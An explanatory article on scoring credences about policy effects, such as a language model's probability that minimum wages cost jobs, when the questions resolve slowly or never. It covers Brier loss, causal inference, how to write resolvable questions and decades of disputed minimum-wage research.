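# Scoring credences on policy-effect questions that resolve slowly or never

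## What it means to score a credence about a policy effect

A *credence* is a stated probability that a claim is true. For example, a language model might give a credence of 70% that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Forecasters have long scored credences about rain and elections by comparing them with what happened. Credences about policy effects are harder to score because nobody can observe the effect of a minimum wage rise as directly as an election result, and the research that estimates the effect can take decades to settle or may never do so. Scoring the 70% therefore requires a rule that turns a credence and an answer into a score, and something that can serve as the answer.

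The problem has some urgency because people now ask chatbots political questions. According to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), about half of US adults use chatbots, and 8% of adults were using them in October 2026 for information about that autumn's elections. Of that 8%, 71% wanted to check whether what they had heard about the candidates or issues was accurate. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter who spent several hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT, including immigration and refugees. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how far leading models can shift political opinions, includes the minimum wage among its test issues.

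OpenAI told NPR that it monitors its models for bias to keep their answers politically neutral, but neutral answers aren't necessarily accurate. A model that answered 50% to every disputed claim would look neutral but give voters no information. Researchers can measure accuracy directly on questions of plain fact. A nonprofit that tested seven chatbots found that 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The researchers could count those errors because they could look up facts such as registration deadlines, but they can't look up the effect of a minimum wage.

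### Calibration and informativeness

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. About 80% of the claims to which a calibrated model gives 80% turn out true. A properly specified claim about the minimum wage is already true or false, so a model's 70% credence in it can match a frequency only across many claims. If the model has given 70% to a hundred claims about policy and about seventy of them are true, it is calibrated at 70%.

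Brier (1950) gave an early example of the check in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often it rained. It rained 40% of the time when the forecast was between 60% and 79%, and half the time when the forecast was 80% or more, so the forecaster expected far too much rain. The forecasts were still worth having, because it rained after only 7% of those below 20%, and the frequency of rain rose with every step up in the forecast. Brier advised adjusting the scale.

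These forecasts were *informative*, meaning that they separated the occasions when the event happened from those when it did not. A model can also be calibrated without being informative. If half of a set of policy claims are true, a model that gives 50% to every one of them has perfect calibration and no informativeness. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, reports the two properties separately when it breaks down the scores of its rain forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness is the concentration of the forecasts (credences close to 0 or 1 are sharp). Calibration comes first because any model can produce sharp credences by answering 99% and 1% at random, and only a comparison with outcomes exposes this.

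### The Brier loss for a credence of 0.7

A scoring rule gives a number to each pair of a credence and an outcome. The one in most common use is the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. For the credence of 0.7 on the minimum wage claim there are two cases:

- if the claim is true, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
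- if the claim is false, the loss is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

The rule squares the difference between the reported credence and the outcome because squaring makes it *proper*. Under a proper scoring rule, no report gives a forecaster a better expected score than her real credence, and under a strictly proper rule every other report does worse. Suppose her real credence is 0.7 and she reports r. Her expected loss is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which simplifies to 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². This is smallest only at r = 0.7, so she does best by reporting her real credence. If the rule used the plain difference (0.3 or 0.7 for a report of 0.7), her expected loss would be 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls as r rises, so she would do best by reporting 1.

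| Report, when the real credence is 0.7 | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Expected Brier loss | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Brier had already noted that a forecaster who enters only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Designers of forecasting systems still adopt scoring rules that reward misreporting. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than she held.

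The 0.21 in the formula is the lowest expected loss a forecaster can achieve. Sempere and Lawsen give the general result that someone who knows an event has probability q, and reports q, still expects a loss of q(1 − q). A perfect forecaster therefore averages 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. Average losses are thus comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, a condition that *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) also states. A forecaster who may choose her questions can lower her average by skipping those with probabilities near 50%, and so can a model if the evaluation lets it decline to answer.

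A strictly proper rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but properness does not determine how two inaccurate reports rank. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters say 0.79 and 0.6. The Brier loss favours 0.79, which is closer. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and it favours 0.6. Choosing a rule is therefore partly a decision about which mistakes matter more, and when two models are close, that choice can change their ranking.

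Suppose the minimum wage claim turns out false, so the model's loss is 0.49. That doesn't show that 70% was a bad credence, since claims that deserve 70% are false three times in ten. We would learn just as little if the claim turned out true, because we would see that 70% of the time from a model whose 70% claims are true 70% of the time, and still half the time from a model whose 70% claims are true only 50% of the time.

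Testing whether a model is calibrated requires a set of claims. Suppose a model assigns 70% to each of ten claims and five turn out true. A calibrated model would do that badly or worse about 15% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of miscalibration. If fifty of a hundred such claims are true, the shortfall is more than four times the standard deviation of about 4.6 claims, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The average loss is then 0.29, compared with an expected 0.21 for a calibrated model and 0.25 for a model that assigned 50% to every claim. These calculations assume independent claims, but policy claims are often related. Ten claims about the minimum wage may all depend on how one dispute over method is resolved, in which case they provide little more information than one claim.

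Average loss depends on how informative forecasts are, as well as how well calibrated they are. Brier's paper includes ten rain forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. The forecaster's average loss, as defined above, was 0.095, which is half of Brier's original score because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain". Someone who said 30% on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but would have averaged 0.21, because those forecasts did not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

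### The effect that nobody observes

The scoring formula needs an outcome coded as 1 or 0. We learn the outcome of an election within days or weeks, but we can never observe a policy effect, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the policy.

If a state with 200,000 restaurant jobs raises its minimum wage and has 203,000 such jobs two years later, the policy's effect depends on how many it would have had without the wage increase. If it would have had 207,000, the policy reduced employment by 4,000 jobs. If it would have had only 202,000, the policy added 1,000. Payroll records include the 203,000 figure, but even better data collection would not record how many jobs the state would have had that year without the wage increase.

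*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the standard account of why a policy's effect on a single unit cannot be observed. For a unit u (a state, a household, a pupil), Holland writes Yₜ(u) for the outcome under the treatment and Y꜀(u) for the outcome under the alternative, and defines the effect as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. A fourth grader who spends the year in a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year in the old one. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and describes two ways around it. One is to assume that units are alike or stable, for instance that a state's outcome before a policy change shows what its later outcome would have been without the change. The other is to estimate the average effect across a population instead of the effect on one unit, using some units to learn about the treatment and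 others to learn about the alternative. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

In practice, the scoring formula uses a *reference estimate*, a published estimate or verdict that stands in for the unobserved truth. Readers need a few terms from statistics to judge such an estimate.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity a question is about, defined by the policy, population, outcome, comparison and period. "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" does not specify one, because the rise could be fifty cents or five dollars and the workers could be teenagers or everyone. The claim may be true on one reading and false on another. The estimand includes a comparison because, as Holland insists, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, which may just be the absence of the first.

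The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the study on new samples. If they estimate a 1% fall in employment with a standard error of one percentage point, the usual margin of two standard errors runs from a 3% fall to a 1% gain. A scorer who marks the claim as true on that evidence gives the credence of 0.7 a loss of 0.09, when the correct loss may be 0.49, so scores against noisy references need correcting. The standard error does not cover error from a bad comparison, which a larger sample would not remove.

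In a *randomized trial*, researchers assign the policy by lottery, so the people who get it and the people who don't differ at the outset only by chance. Governments rarely set minimum wages by lottery, so economists rely on *natural experiments*, events outside the researcher's control that expose some people and not others to a policy, as when one state raises its minimum wage and its neighbour does not. Economists then use the neighbour to estimate the missing figure, the 207,000 or 202,000, and critics can always question whether the comparison is fair. A *meta-analysis* averages the estimates of many studies and measures how much they disagree. This reduces chance error but does not remove errors that the studies share, and economists have argued over the minimum-wage studies for decades.

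### Four situations

How much of this difficulty a scorer faces depends on the question's *resolution*, which is the assignment of an answer so that the credence can be scored. Policy questions fall into four categories.

When a registered trial is due to report results soon, a model can state its forecast before they come out. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economic studies and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' *knowledge cutoff*, the stated end date of a model's training data. The forecasts did substantially better than a prediction of zero effect, and better than the average effect in other papers. The 3,068 results came from 39 papers, and forecasts for the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 3,068 independent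 results would. The models also forecast the size of an effect as researchers would estimate it, which is not quite the same as stating a credence in a claim about the effect itself.

Other questions can be answered only after a long delay. Researchers can study whether public health insurance for young children raises their earnings at forty, but only once the children reach that age. Witkowski and colleagues doubt that forecasters predicting whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030 would wait that long to be paid. A model doesn't need payment, but its developer wants to know whether to trust its credences while people are still using it, and people will have stopped using it by the time the children are forty.

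An answer may also be partial. A good study of restaurant workers in one state is relevant to a claim about all low-wage workers in the country but doesn't settle it. Or an estimate may be precise enough to rule out large job losses but too imprecise to show whether there were small ones. It then resolves "the minimum wage rise cut employment by more than 5%" but not "the minimum wage rise cut employment".

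Some questions will never resolve. Congress did not adopt a $15 federal minimum wage in 2021, so no study can observe the effects it would have had. In other cases the policy did take effect, but the data are sparse and researchers keep reanalysing them without reaching agreement. A credence on such a question can still be reasonable or foolish, but nobody can calculate its Brier loss. Evidence of its quality has to be indirect, such as the model's record on similar questions that did resolve.

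The same dispute can supply questions of all four kinds. Whether a registered study will report fewer jobs for teenagers can be resolved next year, but whether minimum wages are bad for employment may never be. Whether and when a question resolves therefore depends largely on how it is worded.

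## Writing a question that later evidence can answer

"Minimum wages cost jobs" is too vague to score. Before asking a model for its credence, the scorer has to fix five things:

1. the estimand;
2. how large an effect has to be to count;
3. the reference that will supply the answer, and the date on which the scorer will read it;
4. a fallback, in case that reference never appears;
5. the conditions that make the question void, in which case the scorer drops it and nobody gets a score.

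A scorer who leaves any of these open until the evidence is in can end up choosing the answer, even without meaning to.

### Which jobs, and how many

In the poll *Minimum Wage*, Ohio economists responded to the claim that a $15 minimum wage would "significantly increase unemployment". Jonathan Andreas of Bluffton University answered "uncertain" and suggested that the pollsters meant "reduce employment". Unemployment can rise without any loss of jobs if more people start looking for work. The business school Chicago Booth blurred the same distinction when it reported a vote by its own panel of economists. The Clark Center, which runs the panel, had asked about the employment rate of low-wage workers, but Chicago Booth wrote "unemployment" in its report.

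"Employment" can also mean more than one thing. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, re-examined an influential 2019 study by Cengiz and colleagues, which found no job losses from 138 minimum wage rises in US states. That study measured employment as a share of each state's population. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found that population tends to fall after a minimum wage rise, so the share can hold steady while jobs disappear. If a town goes from 100 jobs and 160 residents to 99 jobs and 156 residents, it has lost 1% of its jobs, but its employment rate has risen from 62.5% to 63.5%. When they divided by a fixed population instead, or used the logarithm of employment, they found significant job losses. Their paper is not yet peer reviewed. A question writer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but does have to decide whether the question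 is about the number of jobs or the share of residents who have one.

The question also needs a size threshold. If the question is only whether there was "an effect", a loss of ten jobs across a state makes the answer yes, even though no study could detect a loss that small. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a "substantial" effect in its polls as one large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. Economists can still disagree about how many lost jobs that is, so a numerical threshold is better.

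A percentage of jobs lost is hard to interpret because it depends on how many workers the policy reaches. The *own-wage elasticity* corrects for this by dividing the percentage change that the minimum wage causes in affected workers' employment by the percentage change it causes in their average wage. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, compare two imaginary studies of a 50% minimum wage rise. In one, restaurant wages rise 25% and restaurant employment falls 5%. In the other, retail wages rise 5% and retail employment falls 1%. The restaurant loss is five times as large, but the own-wage elasticity is −0.2 in both cases.

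The elasticity also shows whether the workers gain as a group. At −0.2, job losses cancel about a fifth of the increase in their total earnings, and at −1 they cancel all of it. Dube and Zipperer call a negative effect small if the elasticity is above −0.4 and large if it is below −0.8, but they accept that others may choose different cutoffs.

Recent restaurant data show how a threshold can make a question answerable. Dube reports in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* that restaurant pay has grown about 7.7% more since 2013 in states that raised their minimum wages than in those that didn't. Restaurant employment per resident changed by 0.3%, with a margin of error of 3.3 points either way. Dube puts the own-wage elasticity at +0.03. Dividing the ends of the employment margin by 7.7 gives a range from about −0.4 to +0.5, which is too wide to determine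 the elasticity's sign but narrow enough to answer whether it is below −0.8.

### The reference, the fallback and the void rule

Naming a study in the question may not be enough, because people can cite different estimates from the same study. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (2023) cites an own-wage elasticity of +0.41 from the 2019 study by Cengiz and colleagues, while Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez cite one of 0.018 from its appendix. A scorer has to say in advance which estimate counts. Both estimates are above a threshold of −0.4, so they would give the same answer, which is another reason to use a threshold.

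The source that will settle a question must also be available on the day the question resolves. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has built a system in which language models write forecasting questions. The instructions to the models, printed in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), forbid questions that depend on a one-off report that may never come out, but allow questions that depend on recurring publications.

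Dube and Zipperer maintain and update an online repository of minimum-wage research, with one own-wage elasticity from each study that meets their conditions. The first version had 88 studies, and Version 2025.9.1 has 97 (Dube and Zipperer, 2025, *Minimum wage own-wage elasticity repository*). A question about "the median in the repository" therefore needs a date. It also needs a subset, because in the first version the median was −0.13 for all studies published in journals, −0.11 for the American ones, and +0.02 for those covering broad groups of low-wage workers.

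The repository's median may not describe the whole literature. The repository leaves out studies that don't show that the minimum wage raised wages, since without a wage effect there is nothing to divide by. Dube and Zipperer checked their first version against an earlier review by Neumark and Shirley and found 33 American studies that only the review included. Five of these, or 15%, found a positive effect on employment, compared with 41% of the published American studies in the repository.

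Suppose the question is whether the median for published American studies will be below −0.11 on 1 October 2029. The question is restricted to American studies because the repository's authors plan to admit more countries, which could change the median. If they have released no new version by then, the last version is a poor fallback, because anyone could have looked up the answer when the question was written. It would be better for a named economist to apply the repository's published conditions to the studies that have appeared since. If the economist can't do it by the end of the year, the question is void.

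Void rules can bias a set of questions. Suppose a question about a new law is void unless a journal publishes a study of the law within three years. If journals prefer clear results to inconclusive ones (Dube and Zipperer mention some evidence of such bias in minimum wage research), the questions that get scored will come disproportionately from laws with large estimated effects. A model that assigns high credence to large effects will look better calibrated than it is. The scorer should at least report how many questions were void and why.

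### Five questions from one claim

The table splits the claim "minimum wages cost jobs" into five questions and lists an imaginary economist's credence for each. The first two questions both cover workers with at most a high school education and all state minimum wage rises in the US between 2027 and 2030.

| Question | What supplies the answer | Her credence in "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rises reduce the number of jobs these workers hold? | An estimate chosen in advance | 75% |
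| Is the own-wage elasticity below −0.4? | The same estimate | 12% |
| Did California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, in force since April 2024, leave the state with at least 2% fewer fast-food jobs at the end of 2026 than it would otherwise have had? | The first article on the law in any of three named journals | 45% |
| On 1 October 2029, will the median for published American studies in Dube and Zipperer's repository be below −0.11? | The newest version of the repository | 20% |
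| When the Clark Center's US panel next votes on a federal minimum wage of $15 or more, will over half of those voting agree that it would substantially lower the employment rate of low-wage workers? | The unweighted votes; void if there is no vote by the end of 2029 | 10% |

Her credences are consistent. If the rises do raise these workers' wages, an elasticity below −0.4 implies job losses, so her second credence can't be higher than her first. Together, the two credences imply a 25% chance of no job losses, 63% of losses with an elasticity of −0.4 or above, and 12% of losses with an elasticity below −0.4. Her credence for California is below 75% because that question asks for a loss of at least 2%, but above 12% because $20 is a high minimum.

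Her 20% for the repository is a forecast about research. She thinks that minimum wages probably do cost some jobs, but Dube and Zipperer report that studies published since 2010 tend to find elasticities closer to zero, and she expects that to continue. The panel question is a forecast about economists. When the panel voted on $15, nearly 40% of its members were uncertain, according to Chicago Booth, and with that many undecided a majority for anything is unlikely. (Predicting a verdict and predicting the truth are different tasks.)

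The question also has to name the panel. Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* reports a survey, published by the Employment Policies Institute, in which US economists were broadly sceptical of steep rises and opposed a minimum above $20. Those economists were asked about a higher wage than the Clark Center's panel was, so a question about what "most economists think" could resolve either way depending on which economists are asked and what they are asked about.

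A model's 70% credence in the original claim might answer any of these five questions, or none of them. Asking the model each question separately takes little effort and shows which claims it assigns high probability to.

### Why two conditional forecasts don't give an effect

The difference between a forecast of the outcome if a proposed policy passes and a forecast if it doesn't shouldn't be treated as the policy's effect, because the conditions that make the policy more likely to pass may also affect the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Covid deaths and a federal mask mandate. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

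For example, suppose a bad wave and a mild wave are equally likely, with 400,000 and 200,000 deaths respectively if there is no mandate, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either. The government imposes one with probability 80% in a bad wave and 20% in a mild one. If we learn that there was a mandate, the chance that the wave was bad is 80%, and expected deaths are 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000. If we learn that there was none, they are 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000. The mandate appears to add 84,000 deaths, although imposing it regardless of the wave would prevent 30,000 on average.

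Karger and colleagues fix this problem by asking for a baseline forecast and then for one that assumes the government implements the policy immediately, with all else equal in the short run. The forecaster no longer has to think about why the policy passed, so the probability of a bad wave stays at 50% and expected deaths under the mandate are 270,000.

The baseline forecast includes the chance that the government adopts the policy anyway, as Karger and colleagues point out in a footnote. In the example, the baseline is 282,000 deaths, so the difference is only 12,000. That is the effect of acting now compared with what is currently expected, which may be what a minister wants to know. Estimating the mandate's full effect of 30,000 deaths requires another forecast that assumes there is no mandate, and Karger and colleagues suggest adding one along these lines.

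Questions about minimum wages have the same problem. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* cites a finding that cities which raise their own minimum wages tend to have higher wages already. A forecast of restaurant employment "if the city raises its minimum wage" therefore depends partly on what kind of city does so. Bosse and colleagues propose adding questions of the form "if policy X is enacted, will outcome Y occur?" to their system, to help people understand the consequences of policies. Such questions can test forecasts of Y when X is enacted, but the answers don't measure X's effect on Y unless the wording also accounts for why X was enacted.

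Telling forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect immediately settles what the question means but doesn't make it easier to resolve. In the summer of 2020, forecasters in a study by Karger and colleagues estimated that a federal mask mandate would prevent about 30,000 deaths that year. Nobody could check this estimate against an outcome, so the researchers scored forecasters by how well they predicted another team's forecasts.

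### How often questions go wrong

The best recent figures on faulty questions come from FutureSearch's system. In autumn 2025 it drafted 14,073 questions, starting from news articles and company revenue forecasts. AI agents then kept only the questions they rated in the top category for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Removing duplicates left 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of the year.

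AI agents resolved the questions in January 2026, and an expert forecaster checked a random 100 by hand. Three of the 100 should have been voided, but the agents voided only one of these. They also wrongly answered yes or no on two others, making four errors in total. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of all the questions should be voided (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the agents resolve 4.9% incorrectly (1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly above the 3% and 4% found in the sample because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. The intervals are wide because the sample is small. Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, has historically voided about 8%, which is within the first interval, so it is too early to say that the automated questions need voiding less often.

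In two of the three void cases, the named source never published the figure needed to resolve the question. In the third, a US government shutdown stopped the data collection. The agents also had trouble confirming that something had not happened, such as an addition to a sanctions list that newspapers wouldn't report. A scorer will have the same trouble confirming that no journal has published a study of a law.

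These questions were about events within three months, such as drug approvals and election results. Questions about policy effects run for years and depend on researchers' choices, so they will probably go wrong more often.

### Rules or discretion

One response to these failures is to write more rules. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim argues against relying on them too much. He compares the choice to one in accounting, where American standards try to list what is allowed and international standards lean more on general principles. Rules suit forecasters, who want to know exactly what they are predicting, but people who read the forecasts care more about what the question was meant to find out. Rigid wording can lose that purpose. For example, a question about how many people will catch Covid can turn into one about how fast a country rolls out tests.

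Manheim therefore wants question writers to state their intent, and the resolver (whoever decides the answer) to follow it when the wording is ambiguous. He suggests that "the best published estimate" may be a more durable criterion than "the number published by source X", because source X may close or a better source may appear.

A commenter on the essay objected that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than an occasional wrong answer, and that wording that is clear to one person is often unclear to another. He had lost confidence in Polymarket, a betting site, when he thought it had changed the criteria for a US election market. Manheim replied with a narrower claim, that intent should decide how a question resolves only when its wording is ambiguous.

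The objection is stronger for policy effects, because the resolver may have political views about the answer. If a question resolves to the best published estimate of how minimum wages affect jobs, a resolver who favours higher minimum wages can pick Dube and Zipperer's median, and one who opposes them can pick an estimate from Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez. Both could defend their choice in good faith. Manheim himself says rules are useful when we can't trust the people making the decisions.

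His principles work better for matters where the resolver's politics make little difference, such as what to do when a repository moves to a new address or corrects a typo. The question should specify from the start how to choose between rival estimates. Where some judgment is unavoidable, the scorer can name the resolver in advance, as Manheim recommends, and hide the models' credences from her until she has ruled.

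## Resolving against a growing literature on minimum wages and jobs

A question can specify exactly which literature will resolve it and still get a different answer depending on when the scorer reads that literature. Economists have argued for decades about how minimum wages affect US jobs, and at several points a reasonable scorer might have declared the matter settled. The answer to whether minimum wages eliminate any jobs would have changed from one point to the next, while the answer to whether they eliminate many would have changed much less.

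### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again late that year. They used the change in Pennsylvania as an estimate of what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise, and subtracted it from the change in New Jersey. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

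Average staffing rose by about 0.6 full-time workers per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania, so Card and Krueger (1994) estimated a gain of about 2.8 workers per restaurant, with a standard error of 1.4. On that evidence, a scorer would have marked "minimum wages reduce employment" as false. But most of the estimated gain came from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the answer depended on whether staffing in New Jersey would have fallen as much without a higher minimum wage. The result was also unusual. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) reports that three of the four largest positive estimates in the US research it reviewed come from very early studies, including this one.

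David Neumark and William Wascher doubted the survey and collected payroll records from fast-food restaurants in the same areas. In a reply published in 2000, they estimated that employment in New Jersey had fallen by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger answered with records that employers file with the government, which covered a more representative set of restaurants. They concluded that the minimum wage rise had probably had no effect on fast-food employment, or possibly a small positive one. Economists still didn't agree on the sign of the effect eight years after the policy change.

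They hadn't settled the size either. Starting pay in the New Jersey restaurants Card and Krueger studied rose by about 10%, so a 4% fall in employment implies an own-wage elasticity of roughly −0.4, the threshold Dube and Zipperer now use to separate small effects from medium ones.

### Neighbouring counties

Researchers who compare only two states can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in either state that year. Comparing many states over many years helps, but states that raise their minimum wages may also differ in how fast their economies are growing. Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich (2010) therefore paired neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders where the minimum wages differed. Such counties tend to share a regional economy. Restaurant pay rose on the side with the higher minimum, and they detected no job losses.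 A conventional nationwide comparison did show losses, which they attributed to regional differences in growth.

Dube used the border method again in his 2026 comparison of the 30 states that have raised their minimum wages since 2013 with the 20 that have not. He also built a "twin" of the 30 states by reweighting the other 20 to match their earlier trends. The table gives the differences in growth between 2013 and 2023–2025. The elasticities in the last two rows are the change in jobs divided by the change in pay.

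| Comparison | Restaurant pay | Restaurant jobs per resident | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 states with 20 states | +7.7% | +0.3% | +0.03 |
| Neighbouring counties | +4.2% | −0.5% | −0.12 |
| 30 states with their reweighted twin | +7.2% | −0.6% | −0.08 |

The answer to a question about the sign of the estimate would depend on the row, although all three elasticities are small and none of the changes in jobs is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the question were whether the elasticity is below −0.4, the answer would be "no" on all three point estimates. A stricter scorer might also require the margin of error to exclude −0.4. The county comparison fails that test because its margin on jobs is 3.2 points either way and its pay effect is only 4.2%, so the elasticity could be as low as about −0.9. Whoever writes the question should state whether the point estimate is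 enough.

Dube's figures are for jobs per resident, so Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's objection to dividing by a changing population applies to them too. But if people leave for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage, such as high rents, dividing by population removes a decline in jobs that the minimum wage did not cause.

### Counting jobs at each wage

The 2019 study by Cengiz and colleagues, which section 2 described as finding no job losses, used a method called *bunching*. A higher minimum wage should remove jobs that pay less than the new minimum and create a cluster, or bunch, of jobs at or just above it. The researchers compared the two numbers. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez describe a version of the method that works as follows:

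1. Sort a state's jobs into $1 wage bands around the new minimum.
2. Use states that did not change their own minimum wages to estimate how many jobs each band would have held without the rise.
3. Add up the shortfall in the four bands below the new minimum. These are the *missing* jobs.
4. Add up the surplus in the five bands that start at the new minimum. These are the *excess* jobs.
5. Subtract the missing jobs from the excess jobs to get the net change in employment.

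Suppose a state with 100,000 jobs raises its minimum wage from $8 to $10, and without the increase 3,000 jobs would have paid between $8 and $10. If 1,200 jobs still pay in that range, perhaps because the law exempts them or employers break it, 1,800 are missing. If there are also 1,700 more jobs than expected paying between $10 and $15, employers raised the pay of most of the missing jobs and the state lost 100 jobs overall. Researchers can count these jobs without choosing a group, such as teenagers or restaurant workers, to represent low-paid workers.

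Across 138 minimum wage rises between 1979 and 2016, missing jobs came to about 1.7% of total employment, and excess jobs almost exactly offset them. The appendix reports an elasticity of 0.018 with a standard error of 0.056, so the true value could be positive or negative, but −0.4 is far outside the margin of error.

The method counts jobs only in the nine bands. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez object that a minimum wage can also close a business, which destroys its better-paid jobs. If a restaurant closes, for example, the count misses the loss of a manager's job that paid $30 an hour. They extended the count to all wages and found losses outside the bands. A scorer should be cautious about losses among the best-paid jobs, because an unrelated slump in a high-wage industry could also cause them. With the extension alone, the estimated total effect stayed small and statistically insignificant.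 It became a significant loss when they stopped dividing by a changing population, as described in section 2.

The choice of method can also move an estimate across a size threshold. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez cite two own-wage elasticities for restaurants from a 2024 review by Dube and Attila Lindner. One is −0.03, with a standard error of 0.15, from a method that compares states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not raise theirs around the same time. The other is −0.52, with a standard error of 0.35, from an older method applied to a longer period. The second estimate is below −0.4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.2, so it is weak evidence for either answer.

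### Counting signs and measuring sizes

A scorer can avoid choosing one study by using a summary of many, but economists disagree about the summaries too. Neumark and Shirley found accounts of the US research ranging from "no job losses" to "mostly job losses", so they gathered 70 papers published since 1992 and recorded the estimate or estimates that best captured each paper's conclusion. To limit their own discretion, they emailed the researchers who wrote 57 of the papers to ask which estimate that was, and received replies for 48. Neumark or Shirley had written or co-written 11 of the others. They did not try to judge which papers were more reliable.

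Of the estimates Neumark and Shirley collected, 79.2% were negative, and 46.2% were both negative and statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that estimates so far from zero would be rare if there were no effect. Only 3.8% were positive and significant. With one estimate per paper, 75.7% were negative. If minimum wages had no effect, about half the estimates should be negative, and Neumark and Shirley calculate that so many negative estimates would almost never occur by chance. They call this only a rough guide, because papers share data and authors, so their estimates are not independent.

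The sign of an estimate also depends on whose jobs the researchers counted. In studies of low-wage industries such as restaurants and retail, 64.5% of estimates were negative and the median was close to zero. In studies of the workers whose pay the rise directly affected, all but two estimates were negative. Neumark and Shirley's explanation is that employers may replace the least skilled workers with more skilled ones. If a restaurant replaces a 17-year-old with an experienced cook, the teenager loses her job but the number of jobs in the industry stays the same.

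Dube and Zipperer looked at the size of the estimated effects rather than counting their signs. Of the 72 published studies in the first version of their repository, 51 had own-wage elasticities above −0.4, nine were between −0.4 and −0.8, and 12 were below −0.8. The median elasticity was −0.13.

The two teams have 36 published US studies in common, and they agree on the sign of 33. In Dube and Zipperer's coding, 23 of the 36 found a negative effect, and the median own-wage elasticity was −0.20. Two questions about this same set of studies therefore get different answers:

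- "Did most of the studies find that minimum wages reduce employment?" resolves yes.
- "Was the median own-wage elasticity below −0.4?" resolves no.

The two answers are consistent. A forecaster who expected small job losses would do well on both questions, while one who expected large losses would do badly on the second. "Minimum wages reduce employment" could mean either, and advocates on each side can cite the summary that suits them.

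### Which studies count

The two teams' results differ more across their full collections than across the studies they share. In Neumark and Shirley's data, 28% of papers have a positive median estimate, compared with 41% of the published US studies in the repository. Dube and Zipperer traced the gap to the choice of studies. Twenty studies appear only in the repository. Half of these found a positive effect, and 12 were published in 2021 or later. Adding all 20 to Neumark and Shirley's data would raise the positive share to 33%. The rest of the gap comes from 33 studies, most of them negative, that appear only in Neumark and Shirley's data.

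Dube and Zipperer left out 31 of those 33 because they had no usable estimate of the effect on wages. The rule is sensible, since a minimum wage that raises nobody's pay is unlikely to have caused any change in employment. But it can exclude evidence of large job losses. In a 2016 paper, Jonathan Meer and Jeremy West estimated that a 10% rise in the minimum wage lowers employment across the whole workforce by 0.7%. Dube and Zipperer acknowledge that this implies very large job losses, because the minimum wage affects only a small part of the workforce. The paper is not in the repository because it contains no wage estimate.

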